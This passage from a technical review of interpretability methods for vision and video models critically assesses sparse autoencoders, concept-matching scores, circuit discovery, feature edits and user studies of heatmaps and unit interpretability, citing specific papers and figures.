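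### ImageNet as training set and probe set

Stevens and colleagues trained the SAE on CLIP's activations on ImageNet photographs, then searched the same collection for the images that activated each feature most strongly. People name a feature by looking at these images, and the collection they come from is called the probe dataset.

Showing only the images that activate a feature most can make the feature look more selective than it is. Suppose a feature has an activation of 9 for dalmatians and 6 for ladybirds and dominoes. An ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, so dalmatians alone could fill a display of the top nine, and a viewer would conclude that the feature detects dalmatians. The display also couldn't show any response to things that ImageNet doesn't contain.

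Stevens and colleagues found a case of this when they searched for a "Brazil" feature in an SAE for DINOv2, a successor of DINO. One feature responded to pictures of Brazil, but its strongest ImageNet examples were lamps, so whether someone named it "Brazil" or "lamp" would have depended on which images they saw. They conclude that it doesn't reliably detect Brazilian symbols. In contrast, a feature in CLIP's SAE responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and a famous Copacabana pavement, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag.

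They attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. But an SAE is less likely to learn a feature for a concept that is rare in ImageNet, so a feature may be missing because of the SAE's training images rather than the model. This doesn't fully explain the DINOv2 result, since CLIP's SAE did learn a Brazil feature from ImageNet.

The problem also affects older concept methods. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) explains one scene classifier with three methods, including TCAV, and reports that the explanations depended heavily on the probe dataset. Researchers had mostly chosen probe datasets because they came with concept labels. A simple precaution is to show examples from the whole range of a feature's activations, and from a second dataset, before naming the feature.

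### Loss of continuity in video

A standard SAE encodes each patch separately, so it has no information about which patches belong to neighbouring frames. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how this affects video representations. They trained TopK SAEs on 10,000 clips, using DINOv2 and the video model VideoMAE as backbones and Something-Something V2 and Kinetics-400 as datasets. The SAEs had 6,144 features, of which 64 could be active per patch.

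For DINOv2 on Something-Something V2, the average correlation between a feature's values in neighbouring frames was 0.435 in the raw activity and 0.277 after the SAE, a drop of 36%. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute the drop to the SAE's hard cut-off, which keeps only the strongest features in each patch and sets the rest to zero. This can make a feature switch on and off too abruptly to follow an action through a clip. Suppose an SAE keeps two features per patch, and the three strongest are "hand" at 5.0, "sleeve" at 3.1 and "pushing" at 3.0. If the last two swap values in the next frame, "sleeve" falls from 3.1 to zero and "pushing" jumps from zero to 3.1, although each changed by only 0.1 before the cut-off.

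Their repair adds a loss that rewards similar features at the same position $p$ in frames $t$ and $t+1$:

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},\, z_{t+1,p})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_{t,p},\, z_{t+1,j})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of features, sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates matches from non-matches, and $j$ runs over the patches in the comparison. Without the denominator, the SAE could minimize the loss by giving every patch the same features. A second change, called Matryoshka grouping, requires a fifth of the features to reconstruct the activity on their own. The accuracy in the table is for a linear classifier trained on each representation to name the action.

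| DINOv2 on Something-Something V2 | Variance explained | Correlation between frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activity | | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| With temporal loss | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| With temporal loss and grouping | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for continuity | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The temporal loss improves the correlation, but it trains the SAE for almost exactly what the correlation measures. The version in the last row is also smoother than DINOv2, which is a doubtful improvement because an SAE is supposed to describe the model. It explains only 28% of the variance in DINOv2's activity. At a middle layer of DINOv2, the temporal loss also reduced the classifier's accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%.

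The accuracy figures don't show that the features are meaningful concepts. In a control experiment, Dokme and Vishwanath froze an SAE's decoder at random values and trained only the encoder. This SAE's accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 19.7% for a fully trained SAE, although its reconstruction was much worse.

With the temporal loss, setting the ten features with the largest classifier weights to zero reduced accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features had no such effect. The classifier clearly depended on those ten features. But removing the top 100 reduced accuracy only to 16.1%, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to how much information a set of features holds. The experiment also tests only the added classifier, so it doesn't show what DINOv2 uses for anything else.

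### A score for single meanings

Researchers call a feature monosemantic if it responds to one thing. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score for this, based on how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, and reports that it agreed with human judgements in a large study. Dokme and Vishwanath applied it to video clips. If a feature has activation $a_i$ on clip $i$, the score is an average similarity weighted by activation:

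$$MS = \frac{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j\,\mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j}$$

Suppose three clips have activations of 2, 1 and 1. The similarity is 0.9 between the first and second clips, 0.3 between the first and third, and 0.2 between the second and third. The weights for these pairs are 2, 2 and 1, so the score is $(1.8 + 0.6 + 0.2)/5 = 0.52$.

The result depends on which model is used to measure similarity. Researchers usually use the backbone under study, which gave VideoMAE's features a score of about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37. Those scores would suggest that the video model's features are far cleaner. When Dokme and Vishwanath measured similarity with CLIP instead, every SAE on either backbone scored 0.67 or 0.68. Much of the gap therefore came from how closely each backbone places clips together. If a backbone gave every pair of clips a similarity of at least 0.95,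 even a feature that fired at random would score at least 0.95.

According to the abstract, both backbones produce equally monosemantic features. The nearly constant CLIP scores could also mean that the measure hardly responds to the features, perhaps because most clips in the dataset show hands and household objects. Scores for randomly chosen clips would help distinguish the two explanations.

Comparisons within one backbone look more stable. Apart from ties, the six types of SAE that Dokme and Vishwanath tested rank in the same order for both backbones and both similarity measures. But when similarity is measured with CLIP, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.015 on DINOv2 and 0.006 on VideoMAE. The temporal loss lowered DINOv2's score slightly by either measure, which fits poorly with the paper's remark that the repair does not reduce interpretability.

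### Matching features to annotated concepts

A direct way to check a feature's meaning is to compare it with human labels for images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this with CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on CLIP and DINOv2.

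For each attribute, their MATCHScore finds the features whose on-off pattern best fits the labels. It measures the fit with F1, which is twice the number of correct activations divided by the total number of activations and labelled images. An SAE may split "striped belly" across several features, so the method can combine up to three, counting the concept as present if any of them is active. Suppose 20 images show a striped belly. One feature fires on 12 images, 10 of them correctly, and scores $20/(12+20) = 0.63$. A second fires on 10 other images, 8 of them correctly. Together they score $36/(22+20) = 0.86$.

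A match could still be a coincidence of the dataset. For example, a "striped belly" feature might respond to the reeds behind striped birds. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, and checked the results with a classifier and by hand. In one type of pair, the same bird has a plain belly in one picture and a striped belly in the other. Their second score, TAPAScore, adds the net share of pairs in which features for the new attribute switch on to the net share in which features for the old attribute switch off. For example, shares of 40% and 30% would give a score of 0.70. For COCO, the edit removes an object, so the score counts only features switching off.

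Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. MATCHScore fell clearly for both, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. The monosemanticity score hardly changed on either dataset. Another published measure, of whether an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original activity, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

This doesn't contradict the human study behind the monosemanticity score, because the score may match people's judgments of which single features are clean even if its average over a whole SAE isn't very informative. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score wasn't designed for whole SAEs. But Dokme and Vishwanath used it to compare whole SAEs, which makes their nearly equal CLIP scores even harder to interpret.

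Larger SAEs did not always have better features. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, MATCHScore rose with the number of features, up to 2,048, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A search over more features finds better matches, including accidental ones. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. However, their largest SAE had a sixth as many features as the one Stevens and colleagues trained on ImageNet, so the advice needs testing at that scale.

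Both scores also measure agreement with human concepts. A feature that faithfully captures something the annotators did not name does not raise either score, so the scores are closer to measures of plausibility than of faithfulness.

### Concepts in video transformers

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, present VTCD, a method that finds concepts spanning both space and time without an SAE. It works on each attention head separately:

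1. Group neighbouring patches with similar internal activity into tubelets, which are connected regions that can extend over several frames.
2. Average the activity within each tubelet and cluster the tubelets from all the videos. Each cluster is a concept.
3. Hide large random sets of concepts throughout the network, thousands of times, and record the change in performance.
4. Score each concept by the average loss of performance in the rounds that hid it.

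The third step resembles RISE but hides random sets of concepts instead of pixels. Hiding one concept at a time has little effect because other attention heads carry similar information. For a VideoMAE model trained to recognise "dropping something into something", the most important concept covered the object until the drop and then both the object and the container, a change that a heatmap for one frame couldn't show.

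Kowal and colleagues used the same scoring to rank whole attention heads and removed the least important ones. Removing a third of the heads raised accuracy from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by a third. Removing half left accuracy at 37.8%. The researchers ranked the heads on training clips and measured accuracy on validation clips, so this is good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that are unnecessary for the task.

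The task covered only six Something-Something V2 classes, though, all involving spills. Removing heads used mainly for other actions may help on those six classes while harming the rest. The published comparison also doesn't include removing heads at random. Kowal and colleagues chose the dataset because its actions require reasoning about time, and they didn't repeat the pruning on Kinetics-400, where static cues are often enough.

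### Editing the model

A feature's name is a hypothesis about the model, which a researcher can test by changing the feature and observing the output. Stevens and colleagues encode a patch, change one feature, decode the result, and add back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that only the chosen feature differs. When they suppressed "blue feathers" in a photograph of a blue jay, the classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Their evidence is mainly selected examples like this one.

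*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) links SAE features from layer to layer and tests a similar edit. Many wagons in the ImageNet class "freight car" carry graffiti, and the method found a graffiti feature feeding the model's "freight car" feature. The researchers removed misleading features like this one for seven classes. ImageNet accuracy barely changed (84.9% before and 84.8% after), and the average chance that a real member of the class outscored a picture with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904. A method that analyses all the training images of each class reached 0.917. The seven classes were already known to have misleading cues, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would find an unknown one.

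A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, look for circuits in vision transformers by comparing an ImageNet photograph $x$ with a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which an image generator has painted over the object. Each attention head or other component $v$ then receives a mixture of signals from the two runs:

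$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

where $r_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The method tries the connections one by one and drops each one whose replacement hardly changes the class score. On a ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all of the accuracy on their class.

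The painted copies keep the background, so a circuit can omit connections that the model uses to detect it. Suppose one connection adds 5 to the "zebra" score for the photograph and 0 for the copy, while another carries evidence from the grass and adds 2 for both. Replacing the second connection's value for the photograph with its value for the copy changes nothing, so the method drops that connection even though the model uses the grass. Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to obtain circuits for objects, but their method would miss a classifier's reliance on a background such as snow.

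Their strongest evidence comes from text attacks, in which a word written on a photograph makes CLIP name the wrong class. The cause of the error is known, as it is with a planted cue. They extracted the circuit for the attack, estimated the direction in which the added text shifts each component's output, and subtracted that part of the output. The table shows top-1 accuracy on clean and altered ImageNet images and the attack's success rate.

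| Added text | Clean images, before and after | Altered images, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 57.0%, 55.8% | 34.7%, 50.0% | 39.1%, 2.8% |
| Small | 57.1%, 55.7% | 34.7%, 49.1% | 39.4%, 1.6% |
| Bezel-style | 57.1%, 49.9% | 34.4%, 45.0% | 39.5%, 3.1% |

For large and small text, the edit nearly eliminated the attack and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1.5 points. Random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. The table apparently includes only edits that cut the attack's success by at least 90%, so the accuracies are more informative. Accuracy remained lower on altered images than on clean ones, perhaps because the text also covers part of the object. The edit for the bezel-style attack lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.2 points, which suggests that it also removed something the model needs for ordinary photographs.

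### Other models and datasets

Some features seem to recur across models. The residual replacement study found curve detectors in a vision transformer, built from line detectors much as they are in Inception, a CNN. But Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature for accidents that responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes, while DINOv2's SAE had separate features for visual details such as crumpled metal.

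Kowal and colleagues looked for concepts shared by four video transformers that were trained differently. They found 40 sets of four concepts, one from each model, that covered overlapping regions of the same clips. The average overlap was 17%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets. They kept only sets with an overlap above 15%, which makes this contrast weaker than it looks. Two models can also highlight the same hand, one for its shape and the other for its movement.

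Comparisons between models also need to account for variation within each model. Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for the same class using different samples of images and found that the circuits shared only 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They suggest that several overlapping circuits can perform the same function. A similar difference between two models' circuits may therefore come from the choice of images rather than from the models.

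On Something-Something V2, a linear classifier did better with DINOv2's SAE features than with its raw activity, but on Kinetics-400, using SAE features lowered accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%. Adding the temporal loss raised accuracy to 30.5%. Dokme and Vishwanath think the remaining gap is due to camera movement, which breaks the loss's assumption that a position shows the same thing in neighbouring frames. That can't explain the original five-point fall, because the standard SAE makes no such assumption. The standard SAE may instead discard details of the scenery that help on Kinetics-400.

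The relationship between two scores can depend on the dataset. Among the SAEs that Klotz and colleagues trained on CLIP, those with a higher MATCHScore tended to have a higher TAPAScore on the bird images. On COCO, the correlation was close to zero when the match could combine several features, and negative when it used only one. Choosing an SAE by how well its features match the labels would therefore have been reasonable for the birds, but on COCO a good match would not have been evidence that the features respond when the object disappears.

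## Studies with human users

An explanation can do well on automatic tests and still be useless to the person reading it. In their husky and wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked students whether they trusted a classifier. Later studies gave people tasks with a right answer, such as predicting the classifier's output.

### Learning to predict a classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) counts an explanation as useful if it helps people predict what a classifier will do with new images. In each of three sessions, every participant studied five images along with the classifier's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images.

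Some participants also saw heatmaps with the study images, always from the same attribution method. A baseline group saw no heatmaps, and a control group saw maps of what stands out visually in each image, computed without the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the test, because a heatmap might give away the answer. Of the 1,150 participants, 723 passed the screening, which left about 30 for each condition of each task.

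The utility of a method after $K$ study images is

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct guess} \mid \text{heatmaps while studying})}{P(\text{correct guess} \mid \text{no heatmaps})}$$

A guess is correct if it matches the classifier's prediction, even when the classifier is wrong. People who studied Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves guessed correctly 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three sessions, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for the baseline group. The published overall utility of 1.34 is the average of the three ratios between these scores (1.39, 1.29 and 1.34).

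The study had three tasks. In the first, an Inception network told huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape, so the useful cues were fine details such as veins. The third used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and images from two ImageNet classes, kit fox and red fox. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so a participant who always named the right animal would score 50%.

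The table gives the overall utility of each method. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over the baseline. The last three columns show how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, which matters for an explanation discussed below.

| Method | Utility: husky/wolf | Utility: leaves | Utility: foxes | Similarity: husky/wolf | Similarity: leaves | Similarity: foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
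| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Input × Gradient | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 | | | |

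Heatmaps helped users on the first two tasks, but no method beat the baseline on the ImageNet fox images. Colin and colleagues note that an earlier ImageNet study had also found no benefit.

The fox result rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Each condition produced about 630 guesses, so the standard error of the difference between two conditions is at least 2.8 percentage points. A gain in accuracy from 60% to 65% could easily have gone unnoticed. On the leaves, Integrated Gradients needed a gain of about 8 points to reach significance.

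Utility scores are hard to compare between tasks because each is a ratio that depends on the task's baseline. People did well on the leaves task without heatmaps, so even perfect guesses would have given a utility of only 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score on the huskies task.

The methods also ranked differently on the husky and leaf tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.13 between their utilities, calculated from the table. Colin and colleagues suggest that different methods suit cues of different sizes. Grad-CAM and Occlusion produce coarse maps, which are good enough for a snowy background but not for the veins of a leaf. The saliency map breaks a large area into scattered dots but can pick out fine lines. If they are right, the most useful method depends on the kind of cue the user needs to find.

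### Faithfulness scores as predictors

Colin and colleagues compared each method's utility with its deletion and insertion scores and with μFidelity, which checks whether the attributions of random sets of pixels match the effect of hiding those pixels. None of the three measures predicted utility well. The relationship between utility and deletion scores was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks scored among the best on deletion.

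*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found a similar mismatch with EmoPy, a model that recognises emotions in faces. The study hid parts of the images according to three explanation methods. Human annotators' accuracy on these images ranked the methods clearly, but the model's accuracy did not.

These results don't show that faithfulness is unimportant to users. Deletion and ROAD are both meant to measure faithfulness but rank methods very differently, so a poor deletion score may be weak evidence of how faithful a heatmap is. The comparison with utility also covers only six methods and two tasks where heatmaps helped at all. But a developer choosing heatmaps for other people has no good reason to pick the method with the best deletion score.

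A heatmap can also be faithful but too complicated to read. Colin and colleagues roughly measured complexity by how well each heatmap compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful on the husky task, but the leaf results were inconclusive. The fox heatmaps were no more complex than the others, so complexity doesn't explain why they failed.

### The similarity explanation

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the user still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. To test this, the researchers cut out the most highlighted patches for each class and measured how alike the two sets were, using a metric that approximates human judgements of similarity. Across the three tasks, they report a strong correlation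 between more similar patches and less useful heatmaps. They suggest that above some level of similarity, heatmaps stop being useful.

The published scores support this only partly. The rank correlation between similarity and utility is −0.99 within the husky task but only −0.26 within the leaf task. Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 on the leaves, higher than that of any method on the foxes, yet it helped people significantly, so a simple similarity cut-off doesn't separate the methods that help from those that don't.

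Comparisons between the tasks are even weaker evidence, because there are only three tasks and they differ in much more than similarity. The classifier used a simple rule for huskies and wolves, but its mistakes on foxes may have many different causes, and 15 study images may be too few for participants to learn them, with or without heatmaps. The baseline group's accuracy on the foxes never rose above 62.2%.

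One pair of classes also can't represent all of ImageNet. The 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and Colin and colleagues chose this one because the ResNet-50 made so many mistakes on it. Most pairs probably look less alike than two kinds of fox. Even pairs drawn from the 120 dog breeds make up only 1.4% of the total. But classifiers tend to confuse similar classes, so users may need explanations for hard pairs disproportionately often. A better test would keep the same network and use many pairs, chosen in advance to range from very different to nearly identical.

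Fel also considers whether heatmaps help so little in complex cases because the model reasons too differently from people. He therefore trained models to imitate human explanations as well as to classify, and reports that their accuracy also rose. In Casper and colleagues' search for planted triggers, generated images helped people where heatmaps often failed, which gives some support to the idea that users need to know what to look for.

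### Single units in larger models

Users can examine a model's single units to learn what it responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether making a model larger or training it on more images makes its units easier to understand.

For each unit, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new images and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The study covered 767 units in nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two of the models were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million from ImageNet. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

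Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. Units were also no easier to understand in models with higher accuracy or more human-like decisions.

The 80% accuracy also overstates how easy the units are to understand, because the two new images were the most extreme examples in ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the new images from the 99th percentile of activation instead, accuracy fell sharply. It fell almost to chance when the reference images were artificial ones, generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible. People had learned to recognise the images that most strongly activate a unit but understood little about how it usually responds.

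Later work replaced the participants with a computer. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel use a model of human similarity judgements to compare each new image with the reference images. If $\Delta$ is an image's similarity to the strong references minus its similarity to the weak ones, the estimated chance of a correct choice is

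$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big)$$

where $\Delta_+$ belongs to the correct image, $\Delta_-$ to the other one, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on single units, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. It also correctly predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard.

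Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that units in more accurate models were harder to understand, whereas the 2023 result had shown no clear trend for real images. They checked the score against human responses for only a few of these models.

### Answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-image test. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have been guessing, but they still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, apparently by ruling out the image that looked more like the mid-ranked references.

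In the 2023 study, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT-B/32 80%. The ViT exceeds its new baseline by about 26 points and the ResNet-50 by 23, so Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But this depends on the correction used. As a share of the possible gain above baseline, which was 40 points for the ResNet-50 and 46.4 for the ViT, the two models are equal at about 57%. With either correction, the three-point difference in the original test means little. The automatic score may have the same flaw, since it also compares each image with the weak references.

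Their own study used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Participants first saw images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where. They then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. The study covered six vision transformers and analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives the median click score (chance is 50), the agreement between different people's descriptions, and people's average confidence in their descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5.

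| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four general-purpose models did worse than ViT-B, the label-trained model of similar size. The larger of the two label-trained models had the higher click score, so size alone doesn't seem to be the problem. But the sparse autoencoders were trained on ImageNet, which may have favored the two models trained to predict its labels.

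Features that responded to a small area were easier to understand. The rank correlation between this property and the click scores was 0.91, but both the measure of area and the correct answers for the clicks came from the same heatmap method, RISE. The correlation with agreement between descriptions, which is scored without RISE, was 0.82. Both figures are imprecise because the study compared only six models.

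People were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score and the lowest agreement. A study that measures only whether users find an explanation clear could therefore favour the wrong explanation.

### Comparison with human gaze

Other studies compare heatmaps with recordings of where people look. In *There is More to Attention* (2025), Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari compared seven explanation methods for vision transformers in this way. One of their datasets, MexCulture, has eye-tracking data for 284 photographs of Mexican buildings, recorded while people identified the architectural style. The other, SALICON, has everyday scenes and uses mouse movements as a substitute for gaze. On ImageNet, they ran only a removal test, with no gaze data.

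RFEM-Class, proposed in the same paper, starts from attention rollout, weights the attention by its gradient for the class, and keeps only unusually high values. It agreed best with gaze on MexCulture. AttnLRP had the best score on the ImageNet removal test, but on MexCulture it had the lowest overlap with gaze of all seven methods.

Agreement with gaze measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because gaze data contain no information about the model. Suppose people looking at a husky in snow spend 60% of their time on its face, 30% on its body and 10% on the snow, while a classifier relies mainly on the snow. A faithful heatmap gives the face 10%, the body 10% and the snow 80%. A common measure of overlap adds the smaller of the two values for each region, so this heatmap scores $0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3$. A misleading heatmap that copied the gaze pattern would get a perfect score of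 1. The gaze data would be the same for a classifier that relied on the face, although a faithful heatmap for that classifier would be different.

In practice the two properties often occur together. On MexCulture, the ranking of the seven methods by overlap with gaze correlates with their ranking on insertion (0.85) and on deletion (0.54), calculated from the published averages. This would be expected if people and the network both rely mostly on the building.

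Ayyar and colleagues argue that an explanation can give users valuable insight without being strictly faithful. That may be true, but gaze data alone can't show it. Across the six models in the 2026 feature study, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well a model's important regions matched the regions people attend to and how well people understood the model's features.

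### Other user studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on new explanation methods often include a small user study, but the tasks vary widely. In the *MorphoSHAP* (2026) study, participants saw heatmaps from four methods, including Grad-CAM, for photographs from 150 ImageNet classes. The researchers added a simple category to each label, such as "dog" after "Schipperke", so that participants didn't need expert knowledge.

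*Concepts from Representations* (2026) asked volunteers to judge explanations for images from ImageNet and four other datasets. One of the statements they rated was that the explanation faithfully describes the image. This rating doesn't measure faithfulness to the model, which a volunteer can't judge from a photograph. The study used only images that the model had classified correctly, so it couldn't show whether the explanations help people notice the model's errors.

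Two other studies tested whether concepts make sense to people. *ConEx* (2026) showed 58 participants a highlighted concept and asked them to choose the best match from five candidates. *FaCT* (2025) asked 38 people to judge how interpretable the concepts of a DenseNet-121 were, with and without heatmaps. The study divided its 460 questions among ten groups, so only about four people answered each question. To test whether the concepts help people understand the classifier, participants would also need to predict the classifier's output.

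None of these studies tested explanations of video models or used Kinetics-400 clips, so they provide no evidence that a high score on Kinetics-400 makes a video heatmap useful. The prediction task would be easy to adapt to video. One group could study clips with heatmaps and another could study the same clips without them, then both could guess the model's label for new clips. A third group could see a heatmap for only one frame of each clip. If the third group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from static cues, and the heatmaps would not have helped anyone understand how the model uses motion.
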